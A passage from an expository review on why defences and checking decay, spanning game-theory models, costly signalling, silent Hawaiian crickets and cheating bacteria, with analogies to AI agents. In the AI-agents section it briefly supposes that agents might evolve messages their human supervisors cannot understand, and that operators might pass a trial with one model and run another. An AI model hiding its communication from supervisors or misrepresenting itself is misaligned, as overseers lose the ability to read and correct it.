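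In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) found that without mutation, defectors take over a large population however small the payoff deduction for playing tit-for-tat. They also tested all six possible one-way mutations, in which players of one type occasionally turn into another, and each could produce a lasting cycle for some combinations of mutation rate and payoff deduction. In the case they describe most fully, tit-for-tat players sometimes turn into unconditional cooperators. If this happens often and the deduction is large, defectors still take over. At lower values, the population can cycle or settle into a steady mixture, but universal defection also remains stable, so the outcome depends on the initial mix of strategies.

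Among AI agents, the cycle can continue only if someone can restore vigilance. If the models themselves have lost the ability to check on partners, and not just the prompts telling them to do so, the population may stay near defection for a long time.

### Why unused defences disappear

Some agents might keep their defences through the quiet part of the cycle. Binmore and Samuelson (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in repeated games played by finite automata*, looked for strategies that could do this. They treated a strategy as a small machine whose current state prescribes cooperation or defection and whose next state depends on the partner's last move. Machines with more states are more complex, which counts against them only when two machines are otherwise equally successful.

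Tit-for-tat needs one state for cooperating and another for punishing. In a population of such machines, no machine defects, so the punishing state is never used. A machine that has only the cooperating state earns just as much and is simpler, so it can replace tit-for-tat and leave the population with no defence against defectors.

Binmore and Samuelson showed that a machine called tat-for-tit can avoid this. It opens each relationship by defecting and then cooperates, so two such machines pass through the punishing state every time they meet. In *In and out of Equilibrium II*, van Veelen and García (2012) analysed a similar machine that defects once, then cooperates, and returns to its opening defection if its partner later defects.

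With the numbers used above, two of these machines earn nothing in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 18. If we now deduct 0.45 for the second state, each keeps 17.55. An unconditional cooperator among them works carefully in the first round and gets nothing back, so it ends with 17. The punishing state is therefore worth having even though the population contains no defectors. But every pair loses a round of cooperation worth 2 to each partner, which is more than four times the 0.45 deducted for the state.

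Van Veelen and García point out, however, that this protection is incomplete. The opening defection preserves the punishing state but not the machine's responsiveness to its partner's behaviour. Another machine could open by defecting and then cooperate forever, whatever its partner does. It also has two states, so it carries the same complexity penalty, and it earns the same payoff in a population of the original machines. It can therefore spread by chance, and defectors can then exploit it.

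Economists disagree about how far the original result holds. *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity* (1996) made complexity reduce a machine's payoff, and found that a wide range of outcomes was then possible, instead of only the cooperative one. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, traced the disagreement to the definition of stability. Binmore and Samuelson first compare what machines earn in a mixed population, and compare complexity only if the earnings tie. Under the standard definition, the only stable machine is the one that always defects.

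However, a population does not necessarily spend its time in a stable state. In van Veelen and García's simulations with low complexity costs, populations moved among strategies with different levels of cooperation, and some left universal defection through a series of almost neutral changes.

The most useful lesson for AI agents is that a defence lasts longer if they use it in ordinary work. An agent that starts every contract with a small test job uses its ability to judge a partner's work each time, whereas an agent with a separate procedure for fraud gains nothing from it if it never meets a fraud. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds that complexity costs accumulate over the many settings an agent faces, which suggests that one general habit of checking would be easier to keep than a separate procedure for every kind of partner.

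### Trial periods and reputations

Cheats can also escape punishment by changing partners. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) models a defence against this. Partners follow the same sequence of moves and restart it whenever their moves differ. Stable cooperative sequences begin with a "hazing period" in which both partners defect. Cheats have to repeat this period each time they cheat, which removes the gain from cheating.

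The trial must be long enough to remove the incentive to betray a partner. If agents care almost as much about later rounds as about the present one, the number of opening defections must exceed the extra gain from one betrayal divided by the gain from one round of mutual cooperation. In the game used here, betrayal adds 1 and cooperation adds 2, so one round is enough. In Russell and colleagues' example, both add 2, so the trial must last two rounds. Populations also tend to settle on longer trials than they need, because a wider range of starting points leads to the longer ones.

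These trials don't require a record of a partner's past, so a cheat that comes back under a new name only gets another trial period. But honest newcomers also have to go through trials, and agents that change partners often would spend much of their time in them.

A shared reputation record might avoid most of this expense. If an agent gives up 0.1 to look up a partner before the first round, and the record is accurate, the agent avoids the entire loss of 10 that an unconditional cooperator suffers with a defector. Looking up partners is then worthwhile once more than 0.1/10, or 1%, of partners are defectors. This threshold is well below 5% but still above zero, so agents might stop consulting a record that never lists a defector.

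Communities can counter this by treating indiscriminate kindness as a fault. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, examined 1,048,576 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging others. A cluster of 1,024 was both highly cooperative and highly stable. In all of them, agents in good standing help good partners and refuse bad ones, and observers approve of exactly those who behave this way. To resist unconditional cooperators in every type of game they studied, a community must disapprove of anyone in good standing who helps a bad partner. Agents then have a reason to keep consulting the record, because an agent that stops risks its own reputation.

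In this model, one observer watches each interaction and the whole population accepts the observer's verdict. For AI agents, a marketplace like the one in section 1 could be the observer, if somebody paid for the monitoring.

Norms can also lose the parts that nobody uses. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reputations in groups of three. They found 128 especially robust norms, all of which tell an agent in good standing to help if both of the others are good and to stop helping if exactly one is bad. The norms differ on what to do when both are bad. This almost never happens in a successful population, so selection has little effect on that part of the norm. A community could therefore handle single cheats well for a long time and have no working response to several at once.

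### A model in which users trust or check AI developers

Of the 2026 models, the one in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) is closest to commercial AI, and it includes an explicit payoff penalty for each check. Over ten rounds, users decide whether to adopt a developer's system, and developers decide whether to make it safe. A safe system is worth 4 to the user in each round and an unsafe one −0.8. Making the system safe reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5. The paper defines trust as checking less often, so it can be measured in both people and machines.

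Some users always adopt the system, some never do, and some play tit-for-tat and check every round. Two other strategies check less often with experience. Trusting users play tit-for-tat until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. Distrustful users also cut their checking to a quarter of the time after three unsafe rounds, but they refuse the system. With a safe developer, a trusting user checks an average of 4.75 times in ten rounds, compared with ten times for a tit-for-tat user.

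The table shows the vigilance threshold for each strategy, calculated from the model's payoffs. The threshold is how many developers must be unsafe before a user who checks gets a higher payoff than one who always adopts.

| Price of one check | Tit-for-tat pays if unsafe developers exceed | The trusting strategy pays if they exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 1 | never | never |

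In simulations of very large populations, all developers came to make safe systems when checking lowered users' payoffs only slightly. When checking lowered payoffs by 0.5, the population cycled. Users stopped checking once systems were safe, developers then stopped making them safe, and more watchful users became common again. When checking lowered payoffs by 1, most users at first adopted the technology without checking, developers took advantage of this, and users eventually gave up on the technology.

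The fine for unsafe systems in these simulations was only 0.1, well below the cost of safety, so it could not have made developers build safe systems on its own. With a fine above 0.5, a population in which every user adopts without checking and every developer is safe becomes stable. Enforcement then replaces the users' checks, although the model does not include anyone who has to find the offenders.

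Bashir and colleagues also tested agents that learn from their own experience and choose a random action 1% of the time. These random choices kept some trusting users in the population, and cooperation survived at a price of 1 but collapsed at 2. When agents chose at random 10% of the time, 56% of developers still made safe systems at a price of 2. Occasional random choices kept the watchful strategies available, much as mutation does in the cycle described above.

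### Reading a partner's strategy instead of its record

An agent that could read its partner's instructions might not need to test the partner, watch it or remember it. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 as "program equilibrium". Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The simplest cooperative program compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate even if they meet only once, and neither player gains by switching to another program. In the terms of Hamilton's rule, the program helps only copies of itself.

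Requiring identical text is a fragile basis for cooperation, since changing one variable name makes a cooperative program fail the comparison. Later researchers instead wrote programs that simulate the partner or look for a proof that it will cooperate. These methods are difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the three best programs in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

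Glass replaces the programs with short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps everything. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and determines what the dictator's document implies. Each additional unit is worth less than the one before, so the dictator loses 0.68 in value by sharing, and the recipient gains 3.43. Every strategy plays every other one in both roles.

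The winner of the nine-strategy tournament shares with exactly those players that would share with it. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for the strategy that always shares and 40.4 for the one that always takes. Two other language models agreed with at least 96% of the decisions made by the language model that served as judge. The winning document doesn't specify what happens when two players each share only if the other would. Mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent in that case, and the judge chose sharing. Another judge could have chosen mutual taking from the same documents.

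Reading a partner's strategy replaces remembering its past behaviour, but it does not remove the weakness behind the cycle. Glass notes that, without defectors, unconditional sharers earn exactly as much as conditional ones, so nothing keeps sharing conditional. In the game, reading does not lower an agent's payoff. If it did, even slightly, agents that read would earn less than unconditional sharers whenever defectors were absent.

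One of the nine strategies closes the gap by also taking from anyone who would share with an exploiter, much like the norms that Peña and colleagues found. Unconditional sharers then earn at least 3.43 less than conditional ones. Punishing a cheat left the punisher worse off in section 1, but here the punisher keeps the 60 units, so punishment is profitable.

This strategy has a rival that protects unconditional sharers and punishes those who exploit them. The two strategies punish each other, although both are cooperative. Under strong selection, about 80% of random starting mixes ended with the strategy that punishes generosity and about 20% with the one that protects it. Both outcomes were almost fully cooperative, but unconditional sharers survived only alongside the strategy that protects them.

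All of this requires the agent to follow the strategy in its document. In Glass's tournament every agent does, because the judge acts directly on the text. But a commercial agent could publish one prompt and run another, and García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, think companies are unlikely to fully disclose how their agents work. Partners would then have to verify the document, which is another kind of checking, or rely on signals that are hard to fake.

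### Where the assumptions matter

The ten-round calculations treat ten as the average length of a relationship. If both agents knew that round ten was the last, each could defect in it without being punished later. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. For AI agents, a contract with a fixed end date is therefore riskier than an open-ended one of the same expected length.

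Mistakes have two opposite effects on vigilance. As Toupo and colleagues note, one accidental defection can set off a long exchange of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players, which reduces what vigilant players earn. But mistakes also keep checking useful, because a supplier with broken software does as much damage as a cheat, and breakdowns continue after the cheats have gone. In the worked example, if the share of partners delivering bad work, for any reason, always stays above 5%, conditional cooperators always out-earn unconditional ones and the cycle stops. Checks that catch both errors and fraud are therefore much more likely to survive than checks that catch only fraud.

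The choice of types also affects the result. García and Traulsen object that two of the three types in the standard model are cooperative, which gives cooperation an unfair advantage when selection is weak. When they included every strategy that responds to a partner's last move, cooperation still evolved, but at lower levels. One added strategy, which cooperates once and then always defects, could become as common as the plain defector. Such results also depend on population size, the strength of selection and the mutation rate, as *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) points out.

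Most of these models also treat vigilance as a separate part that an agent can drop without any other effect. If vigilance is a correlated trait, as section 1 suggested it might be, an agent that dropped it could lose far more than the *k* it saved. No mathematical model can supply the value of *k* for real AI agents, or the proportion of their partners that cheat. The formula shows only how the two must compare. If better AI models lower both, by making checking easier and cheating rarer, the formula does not predict which will fall faster.

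## Costly signals in theory and in wild animals

Two agents about to work together for the first time have no experience of each other. Each can claim to be competent and honest, but so can an incompetent or dishonest agent. Animals face the same problem, and for decades biologists' most popular answer was that a display is believable if it uses resources a poor-quality animal could not spare. Such a display is called a costly signal. If honesty really depended on using those resources, competition that favoured agents that use fewer resources would also reduce their means of earning trust.

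### Zahavi's handicap principle and Grafen's model

The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the idea in *Mate Selection* (1975). A peacock's long tail makes him easier for predators to see and catch, and Zahavi argued that peahens choose long-tailed males because surviving with such a tail proves their quality. This became known as the handicap principle, which holds that a signal is reliable because it makes the animal that carries it less likely to survive.

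Zahavi admitted that this is a compromise, because an equally good male without the tail would be fitter, and peahens would do better to choose him if they could recognise him. Females of some species can instead judge a male by watching him for a long time. Zahavi pointed out that warblers take longer to pair in species where the sexes look alike than in species with colourful males. Northern ducks have little time to watch because their breeding season is short, and their males are strikingly coloured.

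*Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) made the argument into a mathematical model. Each male has a quality *q* that females cannot see, and he chooses how much to advertise (*a*). Females infer a quality *p* from his advertising. The crucial assumption is that extra advertising harms a lower-quality male more. In Grafen's example, a male survives with probability *q*^*a* and then gets mates in proportion to *p*^*r*, where *r* measures how strongly females choose. One more unit of advertising multiplies his chance of survival by *q*, so a male with *q* = 0.8 loses a fifth of that chance and a male with *q* = 0.5 loses half.

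In the stable outcome, better males advertise more and females judge them correctly. Suppose that *r* is 3, the least a male can advertise is 1, and the worst male has a quality of 0.2. Grafen's formula then gives these results:

| Quality | Survival with the least advertising | Survival at the stable level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 21% |

The best males survive about as often as the worst, so comparing males in the field would not show how dangerous advertising is. If the worst males' quality were 0.1, the best male's survival would fall to 17%, because each male has to outdo all those below him. Grafen concluded that if a character signals quality, "then it must be a handicap".

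### How large a signal must be

A simpler case has two types of sender, weak and strong. Either type gains 10 if it is trusted and gets nothing if it does not signal. A signal of size *s* reduces a weak sender's payoff by *s* and a strong sender's by *s*/2.

| Size of signal | A weak sender ends with | A strong sender ends with | Who gains by sending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 7 | Both |
| 12 | −2 | 4 | Only strong senders |
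| 18 | −8 | 1 | Only strong senders |
| 24 | −14 | −2 | Neither |

Any signal size between 10 and 20 separates the two types. Strong senders do best with a signal just above 10, which still uses up about 5, or half of what trust is worth to them.

Now suppose customers can test a sender directly, the test is always right, and the sender pays 1 for it. A strong sender ends with 9 instead of 5, so it stops signalling and takes the test. The signal would remain worthwhile only if the test cost more than 5.

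The test can still deter weak senders if it makes some mistakes. If it passes a fraction *e* of weak senders, a weak sender who takes it expects to gain 10*e* − 1, so weak senders stay away while *e* is below 10%. With a fee of only 0.1, the error rate would have to be below 1%, because weak senders would lose less when they failed.

### Honest senders need not waste anything

In the two-type example, weak senders stay honest because a signal of size 10 would cost them 10. The 5 that strong senders spend doesn't help keep anyone honest, so the signal would work just as well if it cost them nothing.

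Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, proved this for a wide class of signals. In their simplest case, a signal has no cost up to the sender's true quality and is lethal above it, so all senders signal honestly and incur no cost.

Lachmann and colleagues use the black bib of male sparrows as their animal example, a standard though disputed case. A larger bib indicates a better fighter and takes very few resources to grow, but other sparrows attack birds with bibs too large for their fighting ability. This works because a fight quickly shows how strong a bird is. A peahen cannot check a male's genetic quality before mating, because it shows only in his offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect costly signals mainly where interests conflict and receivers cannot verify the message.

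The same reasoning applies to the two-type example. Suppose that claiming to be strong is free, customers check a fraction *f* of claims, and a sender caught lying loses the 10 and pays a fine of 40. A weak sender that lies expects 10 − 50*f*, so it loses on average by lying once customers check more than one claim in five. Strong senders keep the full 10. If checks also mistake one honest sender in 20 for a liar, strong senders lose about 0.5 on average, far less than 5. But customers have to pay for the checks, and once nobody lies, they have the same reason to stop checking as the users in section 3.

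Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, gave a more general proof. Suppose a chick begs for an amount *z* of food, which would bring it a benefit *B*(*z*), and its parent does best to give *ẑ* to a chick in that condition. Begging also has other effects on the chick, *T*(*z*). Honesty is stable if, for requests close to *ẑ*,

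*T*(*z*) = *D* − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)²

Adding the benefit leaves approximately

*B*(*ẑ*) + *D* − *ε*(*z* − *ẑ*)²

If *ε* is positive, asking for too much or too little makes the chick worse off. *D* is what an honest chick loses or gains by signalling, and it has no effect on which request is best. *D* can be zero or positive. If it is positive, the signal benefits the chick whatever the parent does.

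Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, concluded that biologists should abandon Zahavi's principle and that Grafen had misread his own model. In that model, males invest in advertising only as much as benefits them, given their condition, and waste nothing. The dispute is partly about words. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) had already derived both handicaps and effectively free signals from one general theory, where the difference depends on what a trait was like before it became a signal. Both sides agree that lying has to leave a low-quality sender worse off.

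None of this guarantees that a population becomes honest. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated a game in which both handicaps and partly honest signals were possible. Evolution was far more likely to produce the partly honest signals.

The evidence on supposedly wasteful traits also favours the critics. Számadó and colleagues cite measurements in which peacocks with longer trains took off faster than those with shorter ones. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) found no clear evidence that any signal is honest because it is costly. They proposed that deception arises when the trade-offs that deter liars disappear. An experiment with human participants, reported in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, also supports the view that trade-offs keep signals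 honest.

If competition removes a seemingly wasteful display from a population, trust may survive, provided that liars still lose by lying. But reducing the cost of signals also reduces the cost of lying. Lachmann and colleagues point out that selection constantly favours less costly ways to produce the same signal. If an invention halved the cost for everyone in the two-type example, a signal of size 12 would cost a weak sender only 6, and weak senders would start to use it. Strong senders could distinguish themselves again with a signal just above 20, which would cost them about 5, as before. But if the invention helped only weak senders, so that both types had a cost of *s*/2, no signal of any size would separate them. Penalties that receivers impose are more stable, because senders cannot reduce them.

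### The crickets that stopped singing

A signal can also disappear because of a third party. Male Pacific field crickets sing by rubbing their wings together. According to *Decoupling of sexual signals and their underlying morphology facilitates rapid phenotypic diversification*, their long-distance calling song mainly conveys species, sex and location, while a separate courtship song indicates qualities such as immune function. The calling song lets females find males, so it is mostly a way to coordinate.

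A North American fly that reached Hawaii some time before 1989 also finds them this way. Female flies follow the song to a male and leave larvae that burrow into him, eat him from the inside and kill him.

Silent male crickets appeared on Kauai between 2001 and 2003. A mutation called *flatwing* had removed the sound-producing structures on their wings. *Rapid parallel adaptation despite gene flow in silent crickets* (Zhang, Rayner and colleagues, 2021) reports that silent males went from 0% to over 95% of the population in roughly 20 to 30 generations, passing 90% in fewer than 20. If they started at 1%, the ratio of silent to singing males must have grown by about 40% per generation, compared with 11% per round in the example of agents A and B in section 1.

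Zhang, Blaxter and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal genomics in Hawaiian crickets reveals compensatory intragenomic coadaptation during adaptive evolution*, list the known drawbacks of the mutation that silences males. Silent males cannot attract females from a distance, have less success in courtship at close range and do worse in fights. Females that carry the mutation grow more slowly and more often fail to mate. Pascoal, Risse and colleagues (2019), in *Field cricket genome reveals the footprint of recent, abrupt adaptation*, found that silent males also have a more female scent. Either the mutation itself or neighbouring genes that spread with it cause this scent.

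Silent males could reproduce more easily because Hawaiian females were already much less choosy than females in Australia and elsewhere in the Pacific. Silent males could also free ride on the remaining singers by waiting near one and intercepting the females he attracted.

That tactic requires a singer, and between 2017 and 2018 the last singers disappeared from the Kauai population. Only free riders remained, yet the population continued to thrive. In silent surroundings, both sexes move around more and females accept mates more readily, which partly made up for the loss of song. The 2024 study also compared the genomes of males caught in 2012, 2017 and 2018, and found signs of selection on genes connected with behaviour in silence. The flies are still there, and biologists have found their larvae in silent males.

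### A quieter song

Some male Hawaiian crickets now purr, a song that is quieter than the old one and covers a wider range of pitches. Tinghitella, Broder and colleagues (2021) studied these males in *Responses of intended and unintended receivers to a novel sexual signal*. Biologists first noticed purring males on Molokai. Regular sampling before 2017 had not found appreciable numbers of them in any Hawaiian population, but by the time of the study they lived in five populations on three islands.

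The researchers played three sounds to female crickets in an arena, and from fly traps in the field.

| Sound | Females that approached | Flies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Old song | 78.3% | 47 |
| Purring | 19.1% | 1 |
| White noise | 9.2% | 0 |

With the response to white noise subtracted, purring was about one seventh as attractive to females as the old song, but it drew almost no flies. In a population where the other males are silent, attracting even a few females with so little danger from flies could be a large advantage.

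This protection may not last. Flies that cannot find singing crickets may have few other hosts, and *Behavioral responses of a parasitoid fly to rapidly evolving host signals* notes that eavesdroppers like these are under strong selection to respond to changed signals.

### Lost ornaments and leftover behaviour

Song is one of many sexual signals that animals have lost. Rayner and colleagues cite a 2001 review by the biologist John Wiens as evidence that species frequently lose conspicuous sexual signals. In their account, a signal that attracts mates often attracts predators too and takes energy to produce, so selection acts against it when these disadvantages come to outweigh the benefits. They call this reversed selection, to distinguish it from relaxed selection.

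In species that have stopped reproducing sexually, females still have offspring, so any effort they put into courtship and mating reduces the number they produce. The few males that still appear leave hardly any descendants, so their courtship makes no difference. A review of insects and related animals found that female sexual traits had declined faster than male ones, as expected if traits that reduce reproduction disappear faster than traits that don't affect it.

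Like the rattlesnake's tail-shaking in section 1, the crickets' singing movements have persisted after the sound was lost. Some silent males still moved their wings as much as singing males do after about 50 generations, even though the movements take energy. This is probably because the nerve circuits that drive the movements also control other behaviour, which a mutation that stopped the movements would disrupt. The movements may also have made it easier for new songs to evolve, since a male with slightly different wings could produce sound again without having to evolve the behaviour.

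Unused defences can be valuable if an enemy returns. Sticklebacks in predator-free lakes kept much of their cautious behaviour, and in a lake where people had introduced trout, that behaviour became stronger. Armour was harder to recover. In at least one lake, losing armour contributed to the sticklebacks' extinction after pike arrived.

Leftover behaviour can fade, however. Guppies that researchers moved to a stream with few predators still schooled after about 50 generations, but in another population, defences against predators had weakened after about 100.

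### What field records can establish about cause

The crickets provide unusually good evidence that selection removed a signal, because biologists recorded the change as it happened. The 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues also found that silence on Kauai, Oahu and the Big Island comes from separate mutations, each altering the wings differently. One mutation might spread by drift, but drift does not easily explain three in the only region where this cricket meets the fly. The traps confirm that the fly finds crickets by their song.

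Silent males took over on Kauai, where infestation has historically been highest, but remained very rare on the Big Island. Nobody has done the decisive experiment of removing the flies from some populations to see whether song returns. Comparing Hawaii with Australia is not a substitute, because Australian females are also choosier. The evidence therefore shows that the flies gave silent males an advantage, but not that silence would have spread if females had been choosier.

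Older losses are much harder to explain. In one group of damselflies, males of several species court females by vibrating their white legs, and males of another species vibrate their legs but lack the white colour. That species may have lost the colour and kept the behaviour, or the behaviour may have come first and the colour evolved later in the other species. Even a clear loss can have several explanations. The biologist Ernst Mayr suggested that male ducks lose their bright plumage where there is no risk of mating with the wrong species. Zahavi thought the plumage had first evolved to show quality.

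### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

An AI agent can have eavesdroppers in a loose sense. If it announces what it wants to buy and how much it can spend, rivals and fraudsters may use the information, not just honest sellers. Operators might then make their agents say less, or look for a signal that eavesdroppers are less likely to notice, like the crickets' purr. But a fly can hear any cricket song that is loud enough, whereas operators can encrypt a message so that only the intended partner can read it. They can also switch all their agents to a new channel in a day, without waiting for a mutation as the crickets had to.

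People who supervise agents by reading their messages are also unintended receivers. If supervision slowed agents down or led to penalties, selection could favour messages that supervisors do not understand. The cricket example shows only that this kind of change is possible when being overheard is very harmful.

Direct inspection is a closer parallel, since the two-type example doesn't depend on biology. A customer can give an agent a trial task, much as a sparrow can test a rival by starting a fight. The rival is still the same bird after the fight, but an operator could submit a strong model for the trial and then run a cheaper one for the real work. The customer would therefore have to repeat the test from time to time without warning.

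## Bacteria that lost or kept cooperation, in the laboratory and in patients

Researchers routinely run the controlled tests on bacteria that are missing for the Hawaiian crickets. They can start a dozen populations from one cell, raise them under conditions that differ in a single respect, and compare the descendants with frozen ancestors. Most of the evidence below comes from two species, one that biologists evolved in the laboratory and one that doctors collected from patients' lungs over some 40 years.

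### A bacterium that hunts in groups

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that hunts other microbes in swarms. When food runs out, up to 100,000 cells crawl together and pile up into a mound called a fruiting body (Max Planck Society, *Watching social behaviour evolve*, 2003). The process takes about three days (Kroos, Wall and colleagues, *Milestones in the development of Myxococcus xanthus as a model multicellular bacterium*, 2025). Around 10% of the cells turn into spores, which can survive heat and long starvation. Some of the others form the base of the mound, and some burst and release nutrients that help complete it. When food returns, the spores germinate together and start hunting as a small swarm.

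The cells coordinate all this with signals. They release a mixture of amino acids and peptides whose concentration indicates whether enough other cells are nearby. A second signal passes between cells that touch. A mutant that makes too little signal forms few or no spores by itself, but it can use the signals of normal cells around it, so the signals are a public good.

### Loss in rich broth

In 1995 and 1996, the biologists Gregory Velicer, Lee Kroos and Richard Lenski tested what happens to these abilities when they are of no use. *MyxoEE-1*, a summary from Velicer's laboratory, describes twelve populations grown in shaken broth with plenty of food. Each day the researchers moved 1% of each population into fresh broth. Each hundredfold regrowth took between six and seven doublings, so the experiment's 1,000 generations lasted about five months.

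Most of the populations became much worse at building fruiting bodies and making spores, and many also lost some of their ability to move across surfaces. What they lost and how they lost it varied between populations.

Because the broth was rich, nothing maintained these abilities, but that doesn't explain what removed them. Chance alone probably wasn't the cause, because a mutation with no effect on growth would rarely take over a culture of many millions of cells within 1,000 generations. The damaging mutations probably helped cells grow in broth, or spread along with other mutations that did.

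Some of the evolved strains were also cheats. When the researchers starved them together with normal cells, they left proportionally more spores than the normal cells did. Selection could not have favoured free riding during the experiment, since the cells never starved and there were no fruiting bodies to exploit. The cheating was a by-product of disuse.

### The same disuse with different results

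Velicer's group later ran an experiment in which fruiting bodies were again useless but other conditions varied. Populations spread across plates of agar (a jelly) for two weeks at a time, and the researchers then moved a sample from the outermost edge to a new plate (*MyxoEE-3*). This selected for cells that could reach the edge and stay there. In *Hidden paths to endless forms most wonderful*, La Fortezza, Rendueles and colleagues (2022) starved the descendants and compared them with the ancestor.

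| Environment | Populations | Fruiting bodies | Spores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard agar, rich medium | 6, after 40 cycles | About as many and as large as the ancestor's | Close to the ancestor's level |
| Soft agar, rich medium | 6, after 40 cycles | Almost none | Drastic fall |
| Hard agar, rich medium, *E. coli* as prey | 4, after 18 cycles | Changed in some respects | Large fall |
| Hard agar, *E. coli* as the only food | 4, after 18 cycles | Changed in some respects | Close to the ancestor's level |
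| Hard agar, *Bacillus subtilis* as prey, with or without rich medium | 4 of each, after 18 cycles | Reduced in every respect measured | Large fall |

All six populations on soft agar largely lost the ability to build fruiting bodies, but none of the six on hard agar did. If loss had been equally likely on both kinds of agar, the chance of all six losses occurring on soft agar would be 1 in 924. Disuse was the same on both, so it can't explain the difference.

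Movement may explain it. *M. xanthus* has two systems for crawling. The ancestor uses both on hard agar, but on soft agar it relies almost entirely on the one that uses hair-like filaments. In the stirred broth of the first experiment, cells used neither. If building a fruiting body requires some of the same genes as crawling on hard agar, selection for crawling there would also help preserve the ability to build fruiting bodies, even though the cells never built any. Prey might affect which crawling system the cells use, though La Fortezza and colleagues also consider it possible that the effect of prey is unrelated to movement.

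The mutations give some support to this explanation. The researchers sequenced one cell line from each population. The lines from four of the six soft-agar populations had a mutation in *lonD*, a gene that cells need to build fruiting bodies, while the gene was intact in the hard-agar lines. The lines from three hard-agar populations had mutations in another gene, *hsfB*, and these were the three populations whose spore production had partly declined. The protein made from *hsfB* activates a second protein, which switches on *lonD*. So selection seems to have acted on the same regulatory pathway in both environments, but at different points and with very different consequences.

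Mutations would rarely occur in the same gene in four separate populations by chance, since each soft-agar line had only about 14 mutations in a genome of nine million DNA letters. The hard-agar lines had about 12 mutations each, so the number of mutations differed too little to explain why only the soft-agar populations lost their fruiting bodies. The shared mechanism is still a well-supported guess, because La Fortezza and colleagues did not test whether a *lonD* mutation by itself helps cells spread on soft agar.

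Side effects of this kind can also create social abilities. Taylor reports in *Evolution of Kin Discrimination* that strains of *M. xanthus* descended from one ancestor evolved separately and came to favour their own kind, although nobody had selected for this. Schaal, Yu and colleagues (2022) found in *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* that cooperators with separate histories could resist a cheater they had never encountered.

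### A cheat that became a cooperator

In 2001 and 2002, Velicer's group mixed cheats with cooperators to see whether the two could coexist. According to *MyxoEE-2*, they used three different cheats, two of which had evolved in the broth of the first experiment. Each mixture started with 1% cheats and went through five cycles of growing in rich broth and then starving for five days.

If a cheat left three times as many spores per cell as the cooperators in every cycle, it would rise from 1% of the population to about 71% in five cycles. But cheats need the cooperators' signals, so their advantage shrinks as they spread. Some cheats outcompeted cooperators when rare and lost to them above a certain frequency, which allowed the two to coexist. In other mixtures, so few cells could form spores that the whole population crashed, and cheats could die out while cooperators survived. Live Science's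 *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* explains that cheats that take over destroy themselves because they need normal cells to start spore formation.

In 2006, Francesca Fiegna and colleagues reported that one cheat had escaped this problem by mutating into a cooperator, which they named Phoenix. Phoenix made spores without help and displaced the original cooperator. The cheat it evolved from could exploit the original cooperator but not Phoenix, so evolution had produced a new type of cooperator rather than restoring the old one.

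A single mutation was enough to restore the ability, in a gene for a small RNA molecule that helps control when starving cells begin to build a fruiting body. The ability was easy to recover because the cheat had presumably kept most of the other machinery. The cheat had also survived several rounds of starvation by exploiting cooperators. Without them, it would have left few or no spores in which such a mutation could appear.

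Group movement has come back too. Velicer and Yuen-tsu Yu started with strains that could no longer swarm together, and some of the bacteria's descendants evolved a new way to swarm using their other crawling system.

Cooperators can also evolve defences against cheats. *MyxoEE-5* describes an experiment in which four populations of cooperators faced the same cheat in 20 successive rounds of starvation. The researchers killed the cheat with an antibiotic after each round and added a fresh copy for the next, so only the cooperators could evolve. The cheat outcompeted the cooperators at first but lost to them by the end. The evolved cooperators also suppressed other cheats, and their presence protected their own ancestor from the original cheat. But when no cheat was present, they made fewer spores than they had before the experiment, much as vigilance lowers earnings among honest partners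 in the models of section 3. They had also gained the ability to cheat on their ancestor.

### Iron and cheating in infected lungs

*In the Light of Evolution* (National Academy of Sciences, 2011) points out that laboratory work of this kind does not show how often such events happen in nature. Long infections come closer to a natural setting. Cystic fibrosis is a genetic disease that fills the lungs with thick mucus, where the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can live for decades. The body withholds iron from the bacteria, and they respond by releasing pyoverdine, a molecule that takes iron from the body's carriers. Any nearby cell with the right receptor can absorb the pyoverdine and its iron, even if it made no pyoverdine itself.

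West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, recommend testing whether a product like this is a public good by growing producers and non-producers separately and then together. If it is, producers should grow better than non-producers when apart and worse when mixed. Bacteria that produce iron-gathering molecules have shown this pattern in experiments.

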